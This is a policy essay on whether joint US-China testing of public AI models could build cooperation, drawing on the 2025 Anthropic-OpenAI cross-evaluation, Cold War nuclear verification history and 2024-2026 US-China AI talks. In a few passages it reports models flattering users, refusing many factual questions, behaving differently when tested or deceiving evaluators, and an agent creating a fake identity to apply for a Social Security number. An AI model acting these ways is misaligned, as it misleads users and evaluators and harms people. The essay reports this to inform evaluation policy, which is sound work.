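The best-known test between rivals involved two American companies. In the early summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their internal safety tests on each other's released models, and they published their findings at the same time in August. Each company relaxed some external safeguards on its models so the other could test them properly. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

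Both companies published unflattering results about their own models and each other's. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini behaved at least as well as its own models overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse. It also found that every model except o3 had some tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. OpenAI reported that the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's reasoning models refused less often but made more mistakes.

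That last result is hard to interpret because its meaning depends on what evaluators want. A model that refuses a question avoids giving a false answer but doesn't help someone who needed a true one. The Network also had to decide how to treat refusals, and it counted refusing a harmless task as a failure. Anthropic and OpenAI did not have to agree on this because they never tried to produce a common score. Each company brought its own tests, so they learned about blind spots in their models but did little to develop a shared method.

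Anthropic and OpenAI's experience shows that a safety exchange can continue despite other disputes. Wired reported at the start of August that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, but had said it would still allow access for safety evaluations. Supporters of joint testing want Washington and Beijing to make a similar exception when they argue over chips.

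The comparison is limited because OpenAI and Anthropic operate under the same laws, many of their researchers know one another, and several of Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Neither had to worry that the other's findings would reach a foreign military. American and Chinese researchers often write papers together, some of which present new tests, but there is no well-known case of a Chinese and a Western laboratory giving each other models to test. CAISI has assessed DeepSeek and other Chinese models, but the American government ran those assessments alone.

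### One Chinese word for safety and security

The Chinese word anquan covers both "safety" and "security", which makes shared terms harder to agree on. In English, people who work on AI usually use "safety" for harm that a system might do and "security" for protection against attackers or threats to the state, although they do not always keep the two apart. The choice between them can be political. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025 to signal a change of emphasis, which a Chinese translation could easily lose because anquan is the natural word for both. The Network later removed "safety" from its own name without adding "security".

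If the two governments agreed to test the anquan of open models, Chinese officials might reasonably expect the test to cover leaks of personal data, break-ins and harmful content. The Americans might read "security" in the English version and think of cyberattacks and weapons. Both sides would do better to leave the word out of the test plan and list the behaviors they want to examine, as the July 2025 participants did when they treated full and partial completion of a harmful task as separate kinds of failure.

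The two vocabularies seem to be moving closer. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, whose title also uses anquan, lists the risks that Chinese authorities want developers to manage, and version 3.0 includes models that deceive evaluators. American and British researchers have worried about this for some time, because a model that behaves well only during tests could make every evaluation misleading. If the United States and China both now recognize the problem in official documents, their evaluators have a natural subject to discuss.

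American and Chinese reviewers would still have to decide what to count. A model might notice that it is being tested, behave differently as a result, or deliberately hide what it can do. In the July 2025 exercise, an agent created a fake identity and used it to apply for an American Social Security number, then remarked that such simulations should be used responsibly. It had noticed that the task was artificial, as the agents did in at least seven English cases. But it did the harmful thing anyway and mentioned the simulation openly, so it seems odd to call this deception. The reviewers could begin by separately classifying twenty transcripts like that one and comparing their results.

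### What would show that rivals had learned

Matching scores in a joint American-Chinese report would be weak evidence of learning, because both teams could get them by running the same script. A record of how the teams disagreed is the first thing to look for. To produce one, each team would write down its settings and scoring rules, run the test, and deposit its scores with a third party before seeing the other's. Singapore's 89.9 percent is informative only because the Network published it alongside the corrected figure.

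The teams would then have to explain the gap. To find out how much of it was chance, each team should run every question several times. In the July 2025 hacking tests, uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, which suggests that five would be a reasonable start. An explanation would be convincing if it identified particular causes, such as a length limit or a disputed rule about refusals, and if correcting them removed most of the gap. It would be more convincing if both teams turned out to have made mistakes. If the Chinese team always changed its method to match the American one, the Americans would have learned nothing, and Chinese officials would probably not agree to another round.

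A second round, with a new model and new questions, would be a stricter test of whether the teams had developed a common method. If they had, their initial scores should be closer together than in the first round, without another exchange of code. If the gap were just as large, they would have fixed one test and learned little that carried over.

The most persuasive result would be for either side to change how it tests models for its own government because of something it learned from the other. For instance, CAISI or a Chinese tester such as CAICT, the think tank under the industry ministry, might publish its rule for dropping faulty tasks or add questions that the other side had shown to be useful. The change would be visible in its later reports and hard to explain as theater, since an agency has little reason to alter its routine work for the sake of a joint announcement.

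## Did low-stakes exercises lead to real verification in arms control?

Supporters of joint testing often point to the Cold War, when American and Soviet scientists helped design checks on nuclear agreements. Bucknall and colleagues cite the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, which led to an agreed verification system within about two years. The experiment is a good precedent for technical cooperation between rivals, but it is weak support for starting small, because each government had to let the other's weapons scientists work at a nuclear test site and both leaders had already decided that they wanted a result. Other projects with equally capable scientists never led to verification.

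### A limit of 150 kilotons

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to a yield of 150 kilotons, the energy released by 150,000 tons of TNT. Both governments said they would observe the limit, but neither ratified the treaty until 1990, largely because American officials doubted they could measure Soviet tests accurately enough.

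Seismologists usually estimated the yield of an underground explosion from the magnitude recorded by instruments thousands of kilometers away. The estimate depends on the rock the seismic waves pass through. The mantle under the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan weakens the waves less than the mantle under Nevada does, so a Soviet explosion produces a larger magnitude than an American one of the same yield. According to Cochran (1987), in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project*, the American government had not corrected enough for this difference and had wrongly accused the Soviet Union of breaking the limit.

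A small error in magnitude can cause a large error in estimated yield. Suppose magnitude rises by 0.75 for each tenfold increase in yield, and the difference in rock adds 0.3 to the magnitude of a Soviet test. An analyst who ignored the difference would overestimate the yield by a factor of 10 to the power of 0.3/0.75, or about 2.5. A lawful 100-kiloton test would appear to be an illegal test of about 250 kilotons.

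The Reagan administration wanted to use a different method, called CORRTEX. Engineers lower a cable into the ground near the bomb, and the spreading shock wave crushes it. The rate at which the cable shortens gives the speed of the shock, which depends on the yield. For explosions of 75 to 150 kilotons, the useful measurements come from a few tens of meters away, so inspectors have to work at the rival's test site.

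Soviet experts replied that CORRTEX worked well for measuring a country's own tests but not a rival's, because inspectors would depend on the host for information about the rock and the position of the cable. Cochran estimated that poor information could make the measured yield wrong by a factor of two or more. He was an advocate in this debate. He worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group that wanted to end all nuclear testing, and he accused the administration of demanding better verification to deflect pressure for a ban.

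### American instruments in Kazakhstan

Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, suspended Soviet nuclear testing in August 1985 and said that verification would not be an obstacle to a complete ban. Two months later the physicist Evgeny Velikhov told an American colleague, Frank von Hippel, that Moscow would let foreigners put seismometers around its main test site. This was a remarkable change, because before the partial test ban of 1963 Soviet officials had refused an American demand for up to five inspections a year. Von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues, who took part in these events, describe the change in *An appreciation* (2025).

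Cochran proposed a joint project on May 22, 1986, and the NRDC and the Soviet Academy of Sciences signed an agreement six days later. The NRDC raised about $1 million in three weeks. *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (Berger, Brune and colleagues, 1987) dates the first station to July 9. By the end of August there were three, each about 200 kilometers from the test site.

The Soviet government would not let the Americans record Soviet nuclear tests. After it resumed testing in February 1987, a military official flew to each station a few days before every test, and the staff switched off and sealed the instruments. Getting the team back afterwards was slow, and in the first weeks the stations were off about half the time. Cochran thought this did little harm because the project was meant to show that a network could detect secret tests, and the NRDC now received advance notice of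 Soviet tests, which the government had never given before.

When the stations were running, they picked up American explosions in Nevada. A seismic wave weakens by the same amount in either direction between Nevada and Kazakhstan. The American government knew the yields of its own tests, so it could use the recordings to correct its estimates of Soviet yields. Cochran reported that the early data were consistent with Soviet compliance.

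Washington was less hospitable to the Soviet half of the project. It limited visiting Soviet seismologists to seven days unless they first went to the Nevada Test Site to watch an explosion and a demonstration of CORRTEX, a visit Moscow would not allow. Cochran called the condition propaganda. The project also helped Soviet officials portray Washington as the obstacle to a test ban.

Von Hippel and colleagues credit the project with reviving support for a test ban in Congress. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to halt American tests above one kiloton for a year, provided the Soviet Union continued its own halt, but American testing continued until 1992. The NRDC moved faster than any government would have, but it could not have entered Kazakhstan without Gorbachev's new policy, and the plan still met strong opposition in the Politburo. The project therefore only partly supports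 the conclusion of Amramina and Pilipenko, writing in Russian, that non-governmental organizations can achieve what politicians cannot.

### The explosions of 1988

The official experiment began with the narrower aim of settling the dispute over yields. Specialists from the American and Soviet weapons laboratories met in Geneva in 1987 to help diplomats do this, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. At the Washington summit that December, the two governments agreed to measure each other's explosions, and their foreign ministers signed the detailed agreement in May 1988.

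Each country would set off one explosion at its own test site. Each side would measure both explosions, close up by the speed of the shock wave and from a distance by seismology. The Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* reported that technicians from both countries had been working together in Nevada since April. On August 17 the Americans set off an explosion called Kearsarge, with a planned yield of 100 to 150 kilotons. The Soviet explosion followed near Semipalatinsk in September.

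Measuring the same explosion with two methods let each side check the other's claims. If the close-in measurements were sound, they would show how far off the estimates from distant stations were. Each team could also see whether the other's equipment gave the same answer as its own. In a statement on the day of the Nevada test, the White House said the United States wanted to give the Soviet Union the information it needed to accept routine American use of CORRTEX (Reagan Library, 1988).

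The two governments signed a new verification protocol in June 1990, and the treaty entered into force that December. The protocol applied to tests with planned yields above 50 kilotons. It included both seismic monitoring and close-in measurement, so each side got the method it had preferred. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the experiment with making ratification possible.

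The American inspectors never used their new rights on a Soviet explosion, because the last Soviet test took place in October 1990, a few weeks before the treaty entered into force. But the experiment had removed an obstacle to ratification and given both sides practice in hosting inspectors. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical delegation, thought its main result was "the chance for interpersonal communications with the American nuclear physicists". By 1993 he was Russia's minister of atomic energy, and American and Russian weapons laboratories were working together to secure nuclear material. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies traces that cooperation back to 1988. This is probably the best historical support for the idea that working together once makes it easier to do so again.

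### Practice on earthquakes

The closest precedent for testing a public AI model is less famous. In 1973 two Swedish defense researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, left an expert meeting in Geneva convinced that occasional meetings would achieve nothing. They wanted a permanent group with a clear mandate, and the international disarmament conference in Geneva set one up three years later, according to *The GSE Story* by Console (2025), one of the group's Italian members.

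The Group of Scientific Experts did not negotiate a test ban. Its job was to work out which seismic stations a monitoring system would need, how they would send their data, and how international centers would process it. It tried out its ideas in three large exercises:

- In 1984, stations mostly sent short reports over the telex links that weather services used. A report gave the time a signal arrived and its size.
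- In 1991, stations also sent full recordings, about three megabytes a day, to experimental centers in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia. A United Nations document records a week-long rehearsal with 24 countries in late 1990.
- From 1995 to 2000, a prototype center in Arlington ran continuously and received data from more than 200 facilities. Over 50 countries took part.

The prototype was already running when the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996. Its software went to the treaty's monitoring center in Vienna, and many of the experts later worked for the new organization or took part in its expert meetings.

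In these trials the experts mainly exchanged data about natural earthquakes, which revealed nothing about anyone's weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union both took part, and a Chinese expert was attending by 1986. Every side can examine an earthquake without the others' permission, as it can a public AI model. Supporters of joint testing could fairly cite the trials as a low-stakes exercise that became real verification.

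The seismic exercises led to real verification partly because earthquakes and underground explosions produce the same kinds of signal in the same instruments. A network that could locate a small earthquake in Central Asia was close to being able to locate a small explosion there. Practice on public AI models would carry over less well to secret ones, because evaluators might never get access to the secret models. Seismology also changed slowly enough for methods from 1984 to be useful in 1996, whereas a procedure developed over ten years for today's AI models would probably have to be redone.

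The experts also kept meeting for over a decade with no treaty in prospect. The United States broke off talks on a complete ban after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and Reagan did not resume them. The group's work gave governments a tested design for monitoring when they finally wanted a ban, but there is little sign that it made them want one. The monitoring system is operating, but the treaty has still not entered into force because nine countries that must ratify it, including the United States, have not done so.

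### Exchanges with Chinese laboratories

The record between the United States and China is less encouraging. Hecker (2026), who directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997, gives an insider's account of it in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*.

China's weapons scientists were surprisingly open at first. In 1990 they showed five Americans the Lop Nur test site and several other facilities, although they knew that only two of the visitors were weapons scientists. The other three were associated with intelligence analysis. AFSA, the American diplomats' association, reports that what the visitors learned about the geology and depth of the test tunnels later helped the United States estimate the yields of Chinese weapons more precisely. Both sides therefore had reason to suspect spying under cover of science.

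In July 1994 the State Department authorized a formal program between the laboratories. Hecker wanted to begin with basic research, which he considered the best way to build trust. Washington was worried about espionage and allowed only work on nonproliferation and the protection of nuclear materials, supervised by a committee from six agencies. Prindle's *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (1998) adds that the Chinese institutes had much less experience with technical arms control, so much of the work was training.

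The safe subjects were marginal to the work of the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons. Its former director Hu Side later told Hecker that only about 100 of its 20,000 employees worked on them. Hecker thinks the American laboratories lost, as a result, the close contact with weapons scientists that had made the program valuable. A joint AI test on a dull subject could have the same problem, because the people who know most about dangerous capabilities might not take part.

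The program still led to workshops from 1996 and joint projects from 1997. In June 1998 the two sides spent a week in Beijing showing Chinese officials and nuclear managers how to combine technologies for guarding and tracking nuclear material.

A House committee under Representative Christopher Cox had been investigating whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its missiles. In October 1998 it widened its inquiry to the nuclear laboratories. The committee finished the classified version of its report in January 1999 and concluded that China had stolen design information about the most advanced American warheads. The press made this a sensation in March, and the program stopped.

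The evidence against the exchanges was thin. The espionage inquiry started with documents that a Chinese informant gave the CIA in 1995. A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that China had obtained classified information by spying, but it also asked for a separate assessment of the laboratory contacts and noted their possible value for safety. Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999), writing for Stanford in *The Cox Committee Report*, found factual errors and unwarranted conclusions in the committee's own report. The rebuttal *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* argues that elaborate controls governed the exchanges from the beginning. Some of the committee's critics had personal ties to the program, but Hecker is probably right that nobody has proven the accusations about Los Alamos.

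The controls may well have protected the secrets without saving the program. Similarly, the organizers of an American-Chinese test of a public AI model could share nothing sensitive and still have to stop because a Chinese company had copied an American model, or because Congress had decided that all contact was naive.

The cooperation was hard to restart. In the early 2000s the Chinese general in charge of weapons research asked for a letter from Washington stating that the earlier work had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, who ran the American nuclear weapons agency, could get colleagues to agree to "legal" but not to "beneficial". Civilian cooperation resumed, and Americans helped secure radioactive material near the sites of the 2008 Beijing Olympics, but the weapons laboratories did not return to the old program. In 2014 the physicist Hui Zhang was still suggesting that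 they start again with less sensitive work, according to Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014).

Friendly contact also gave the Americans an incomplete view of what China was doing. In October 1994 Hecker spent a week at the weapons academy's main site, where his hosts were candid and eager to cooperate. He did not know that the academy was conducting a nuclear test at Lop Nur that same week. His hosts had told him they expected to carry out a few more tests before a ban, so they had not exactly deceived him.

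### A warhead check that nobody adopted

The Trilateral Initiative had the opposite problem. Its scientists solved much of a hard technical puzzle but then had no use for the solution. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency began it in 1996 so that the agency's inspectors could confirm that plutonium from dismantled weapons was staying out of new ones, even while some of it was still in secret shapes.

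In 1989 Velikhov and the NRDC arranged for American and Soviet scientists to take radiation measurements of a real warhead aboard a Soviet cruiser in the Black Sea, over the objections of the Soviet Union's leading weapons designer. Detailed measurements of this kind can reveal how a warhead is built, so the specialists in the Trilateral Initiative, who wanted a method that governments could accept for routine use, developed an "information barrier." A detector inside a sealed system would check whether a container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was of weapons quality, and whether there was at least an agreed amount. The inspector would see only a green or a red light. Harack's proposal for approved programs that inspect an AI developer's private data relies on the same principle.

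The specialists demonstrated prototypes and drafted a model agreement, but the work ended in 2002 without either country putting any material under the new system. Neither government was obliged to do so, and the presidents who started the project had left office. Joint AI tests and research on AI verification could both end the same way.

### What a test of a public model could reproduce

In 1988 the scientists measured yield, which the treaty limited, so their conflicting numbers mattered to an agreement both governments had already signed. A joint fraud test would not bear on any agreement, because neither government has promised to keep a model's score below any limit.

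The teams could repeat the comparison of methods by testing the same model in two ways, exchanging data and looking for the causes of any difference, as the American, British and Singaporean institutes did with school arithmetic. It would be harder to know which result was right, because an explosion releases a definite amount of energy however well anyone measures it, while a model's score depends on how well testers draw out its abilities. A better prompt could later reveal an ability that both teams missed.

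The Soviet government decided that the benefit of admitting American scientists was worth the exposure. Joint tests of public AI models could not reproduce that decision, because testing a public model does not require one.

The two governments could come closer to the conditions of 1988 by first agreeing on a limit for open releases. For example, each might promise not to let companies publish the weights of a model that solved more than 20 percent of an agreed set of hacking tasks, with specified tools and a fixed number of attempts. A joint test of an existing model would then measure what the agreement limited. If the American team got 24 percent and the Chinese team 17, the dispute would resemble the old one over Soviet yields, and the teams would have a good reason to settle it. The 1990 protocol also provided for measuring tests from 50 kilotons, a third of the limit, which left a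 wide margin for error. An AI agreement could similarly require joint testing of any model that scored above 7 percent.

Timing is the main weakness of this idea. If a country broke the yield limit, its rival could detect the explosion and object before the next one. But nobody can recall a model's weights after people have copied them, so the governments would want to test before release, when the model is still secret. They would then need the access that testing public models was supposed to make unnecessary. A government could also obey the agreement by keeping its most dangerous systems private.

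### Political will and technical work

Political decisions seem to have come first. Gorbachev halted testing before the NRDC placed its instruments, and he and Reagan agreed on the 1988 experiment before the weapons scientists planned it in detail. But the experiment was probably more than a formality, since the two governments settled the dispute within two years of the explosions after failing to do so for fourteen years. It gave American officials a demonstration of the method they had been demanding and let Soviet experts examine a method they distrusted.

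This fits Nancy Gallagher's argument in *The Politics of Verification* (1999) that disputes over verification are largely political, because people who disagree about whether an agreement is desirable will also disagree about how much checking is enough. Better instruments alone do not settle these disputes. Cochran's complaint about the yield estimates illustrates this. He thought seismologists had already discredited the evidence of Soviet cheating by 1987, yet the administration continued to demand CORRTEX.

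On this view, an exercise helps most when it answers an objection that a powerful skeptic has raised. A joint test of Qwen would not answer American skeptics who say they cannot verify China's promises, because hardly anyone doubts that the United States can test Qwen.

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) helps explain why such objections are hard to answer. They argued that monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that its rival gains a military advantage, and that often no arrangement does both. Measuring the yield of an explosion was intrusive but told the visitors fairly little about the weapon's design. Testing a public AI model avoids the problem only because there are no secrets left to protect, whereas an inspector examining the training of a secret model might learn how to build one. Tools like the information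 barrier can ease this trade-off, but the Trilateral Initiative suggests that governments may not use them.

Supporters of joint testing can find a better argument in Jeffrey Ding's *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), which studies when countries share nuclear safety technology with rivals. One example is permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. The United States explained the basic idea of these locks to the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. According to Bucknall and colleagues, this was possible because both sides wanted to prevent an accidental war and the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing weapon secrets. In the early 1980s, Chinese specialists asked for the same technology through Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos who had visited China's Lop Nur test site. Hecker recounts that the Energy Department refused,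 citing the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, and that Agnew thought this very shortsighted.

Ding argues that a technology's complexity strongly affects how it can be shared. A government can explain a simple idea in a conversation, but a complicated system involves detailed and partly unwritten knowledge, which scientists are unlikely to share safely until they have worked together for some time. Much of the skill in making AI models safe probably depends on such knowledge. A modest joint test could help evaluators build the relationships they would need to share it, even if the test did nothing to help verify a treaty.

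Such relationships do not last without political support. *The Lessons of U.S.-Russian Materials Security Cooperation* (2011) finds that this work went best when officials set the goals and found the money while scientists built trust and ran the projects. The program with China never had that balance, because six agencies supervised the scientists closely and the program's strongest backer in the Energy Department, Charles Curtis, left in 1997. For a joint test of a public AI model, the equivalent would be an official in each government who could say what future commitment the test was meant to help verify, and who would defend it to Congress or the party leadership when the next spying scandal broke.

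## What have official US-China talks on AI promised and delivered?

Official talks are the closest thing to a test of the idea that small, symbolic contact leads to practical cooperation. The American and Chinese governments have discussed AI on and off since May 2024. They have issued several statements, but only one of their promises came with a date, and outsiders can see very little work that followed.

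| Occasion | Promise | Date set | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | A first official meeting on AI | None for a second | Whether a second meeting followed |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans will control any decision to use nuclear weapons | None | The wording, but not the practice |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Official talks and a "protocol" on best practices | None | Whether anyone publishes a protocol |
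| Washington, September 2026 | Regular AI talks and a channel for reporting incidents | November for the next exchange | Whether the exchange takes place, and who attends |
| Bessent's speech, November 10, 2026 | An exchange of best practices for testing | None | Whether either side publishes what it shared |
| Shenzhen, November 19, 2026 | Humans will take part in military decisions | None | Almost nothing, because there is no written text |

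### From Geneva to Beijing

White House and State Department officials led the American side in Geneva, and China sent officials from the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania. Asia Society argues that the talks lapsed mainly because generalists ran them without the backing of an agency that had both expertise in advanced models and authority over them. The State Department post responsible for the talks disappeared when the Biden administration left office. The Carnegie Endowment, by contrast, credits the Americans with bringing technical experts, but by both accounts the two countries' model testers did not meet.

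In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Nobody outside the two governments can check whether humans do, since that would mean inspecting a rival's nuclear command system. But the leaders' successors can repeat or abandon the statement. Before the September 2026 summit, Asia Society called it the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached.

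The next promise came in May 2026, when Trump visited Beijing. Anthropic's Mythos model had recently exposed serious flaws in widely used software, and banks were hurrying to repair their systems. Bessent told CNBC that the two governments would set up a protocol on best practices for keeping such models away from terrorists, criminals and other non-state actors. "The two AI superpowers are gonna start talking," he said, as quoted in *US can hold AI talks with China* (Avcioglu, 2026).

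Bessent gave no date for the protocol, and he seemed to have an American document in mind. He said the Chinese were willing to talk because the United States was ahead. He also said the United States would put "US best practices, US values" into AI models and then "roll those out to the world", according to AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*. A protocol written that way would not meet Cai Cuihong's condition of reciprocity.

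Beijing listed the new talks as a formal result of the summit. Washington had not issued a similar statement when Asia Society published its analysis, so on the American side the agreement rested largely on what Bessent had said on television. Asia Society saw this as an early sign that the Chinese government was better prepared for the talks. By September, news reports seem to have stopped mentioning the protocol and described other promises instead.

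### Two versions of one agreement

Bessent sent mixed messages in the weeks before Xi's visit to Washington. On September 9, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026) reported his warning that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race. A week later, he told Axios that he was open to discussing "shared risks" with the Chinese (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *Scoop*).

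On September 20, in Manhattan, Treasury Secretary Bessent proposed to Chinese officials that each country alert the other to serious AI incidents. He kept chip export controls out of the proposal, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The Chinese account, in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), called the exchanges candid and constructive and described them as part of economic and trade consultations. A Treasury secretary leads the AI talks because they grew out of trade negotiations.

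After the summit a few days later, each government published its own account of what the leaders had agreed. In both accounts, the governments promised a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI (the Dialogue), a further exchange by or in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Rivals' accounts of a summit often barely overlap, so these shared commitments suggest that officials had worked on the substance together beforehand.

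The two governments differ most clearly on what to call the talks. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reported that Trump and Xi had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". The Chinese Foreign Ministry called the same talks the "China-US AI Dialogue", according to China Daily. Trump's administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, but most researchers reserve the term for systems far more capable than people. A Chinese official who read the American name in the researchers' sense might conclude that the talks did not cover small public models, the kind a joint test would probably use, although the Chinese name clearly includes them.

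The promised dates also differ slightly. The White House promised the next "high-level exchange" by November, according to ChinaTechNews' *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026), while the Chinese ministry promised it in November. An October meeting would therefore have fit only the White House's wording. Both called it the "next" exchange, which suggests that they counted the September talks as the first.

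As reported in the press, neither version promised testing. An exchange of views is easy to deliver because it takes only one conversation. Beijing still called the Dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026).

The incident channel should be easier to judge, because it either exists or does not. But for weeks it was described only as a plan. On October 3, more than a week after the leaders met, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) implied that the proposal had yet to be made. The headline may reflect loose wording or an interview recorded earlier. In November, Bessent said the two sides had agreed to establish a channel, which is weaker than saying that one was working.

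At the Brookings event in October, Sheehan and Kyle Chan had modest hopes for the November session. They wanted the governments to turn the talks into a structured, continuing dialogue and to find a way to communicate about fast-moving cross-border incidents. Chan thought both were feasible. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, wanted the talks to concentrate on standards, principles and guidelines because he thought arms control was the wrong framework at this stage. He said the two countries saw the risks differently and lacked the data needed for arms control negotiations.

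Lewis's point about data is a better argument for joint testing than most that supporters have offered. Two governments will struggle to agree on a limit if they cannot agree on how often a model does something dangerous. Shared measurements of public models would supply some of the missing data, at least on the dangers those models pose.

### The sentence about testing

Bessent came closest to the subject of joint testing in his November 10 speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said he expected the two sides to share good methods for testing advanced models "before their release" and best practices for keeping human judgment in command of the technology. The Straits Times and Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quote the sentence in identical words. The Treasury released the remarks as prepared for delivery, according to Newsroom America's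 *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026).

The sentence does not imply a shared test. Bessent said that he expected the exchange, whereas he said the two sides had agreed on the incident channel. He may just have chosen a softer verb, but he did not claim that China had promised anything about testing. The two governments could also exchange best practices without running any tests. For example, an American official could trade a guide to writing good test questions for a Chinese one and truthfully report an exchange.

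The words "before their release" make a shared test even less likely, because neither government is likely to give the other access to an unreleased model. Bessent was therefore talking about advice that each government would apply to its own companies. If the advice were detailed enough for the two sides to compare their methods, the exchange could grow into a parallel test, but nothing in the speech commits either side to that.

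It is also unclear how much advice the Americans could give, because some of their testing is secret. An executive order of June 2026 set up a process for testing the most advanced models before release. According to Asia Society, national security agencies lead the process in coordination with CAISI, and developers may volunteer their models up to 30 days early. The tests focus on cyberattacks, and the government keeps the benchmark secret because its thresholds could reveal something about American cyber operations. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency has been testing Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a Top Secret setting since April 2024.

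So American officials could not tell their Chinese counterparts much about the most developed US practice for testing models before release. CAISI's ordinary methods are easier to share, but administration officials reportedly told it in June to stop publishing its evaluation reports while they put the new order into effect. The new American process mainly tests for cyberattacks, and Asia Society considers cyber operations especially sensitive because of Chinese intrusions into American infrastructure and American complaints about copied models. It suggests that biological, nuclear and similar dangers may be the easiest place to begin technical exchanges, since neither country wants such knowledge to spread to third parties.

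China would also have difficulty. Its regulators have plenty of experience assessing models before release, but much of it concerns political content that American officials would not want to hear about. An exchange limited to topics both sides were comfortable discussing might contain little beyond general advice that is already public.

Supporters of joint testing could use this to their advantage. The easiest way to explain a testing method is to demonstrate it, and both sides can do that on a public model without revealing a company's secrets. If the Dialogue takes up testing and officials quickly run out of general advice to discuss, a small exercise on an open-weight model would be a natural next item. This is only a possibility for now, because neither government has publicly mentioned such an exercise.

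### What the leaders said in Shenzhen

Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the Dialogue. The leaders met there on November 19, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, but described different aims. Trump told the summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, VOA reported. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate in preventing security risks and to keep AI under human control. In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account, Trump also called for cooperation, but the account describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

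The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. He first said that humans should always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but later in the interview he said that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. Only the first version would clearly cover a drone choosing between targets. Without a written text, it is unclear which version Xi accepted, if either.

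That day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin did issue a written declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", according to News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). Officials could reuse that sentence from the 1985 Reagan-Gorbachev summit. For AI, they could have started from the sentence agreed in Lima. The Shenzhen understanding covers far more of what armies do than the Lima sentence, but it is harder to hold anyone to.

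Trump went further than Bessent. At the White House on November 20 he announced "joint guardrails", and he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if they destroyed trillions of dollars of value. He did not name any rule. Frudd (2026) collected these remarks in *Bessent*, a report for The Epoch Times. They do not strictly contradict what Trump had said in Shenzhen, because he could reject global rules and still want modest ones at home or with a single partner.

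A new order to the armed forces or a new law would be a sign that Washington took the military understanding seriously. In September Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. In June Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills that aim to preserve human accountability and judgment in the military, but Congress has not passed them. Creating the command would not break a promise to keep humans involved, but leaving that promise out of its rules would suggest that Washington did not take it seriously.

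The talks did not soften American policy on chips. On the Monday before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centers, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne. In the CNBC interview about the understanding with Xi, Bessent called Chinese AI models "dangerous" and said the best defense was for American laboratories to stay ahead.

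No public report up to November 24, 2026 describes a separate session of the Dialogue in November, which is weak evidence that none took place. Officials may have met quietly in Shenzhen, the governments may count the leaders' own meeting as the promised exchange, and a few days of the month remained. But neither government has published an agenda, a list of participants or a result that would show that Sheehan's and Chan's hopes were met. The next obvious occasion is in mid-December, when Trump and Xi are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.

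### What each leader gained

Both leaders benefited from Shenzhen, though outsiders can identify no AI policy that either changed. Trump could tell Americans worried about AI that he had obtained guardrails, and tell the industry that he had refused to stifle it. He also rejected global rules in front of other Pacific leaders while staying on good terms with Xi.

Xi, as host, could present China as the country asking for cooperation while the American president resisted it. He had made a similar case in Shanghai in July, when he called for shared rules and technical standards. China's Foreign Ministry also told Chinese readers that Trump wanted to cooperate, and American officials had described the two countries as the world's leading AI powers all year. That recognition has some value for a government that has spent years under American chip restrictions.

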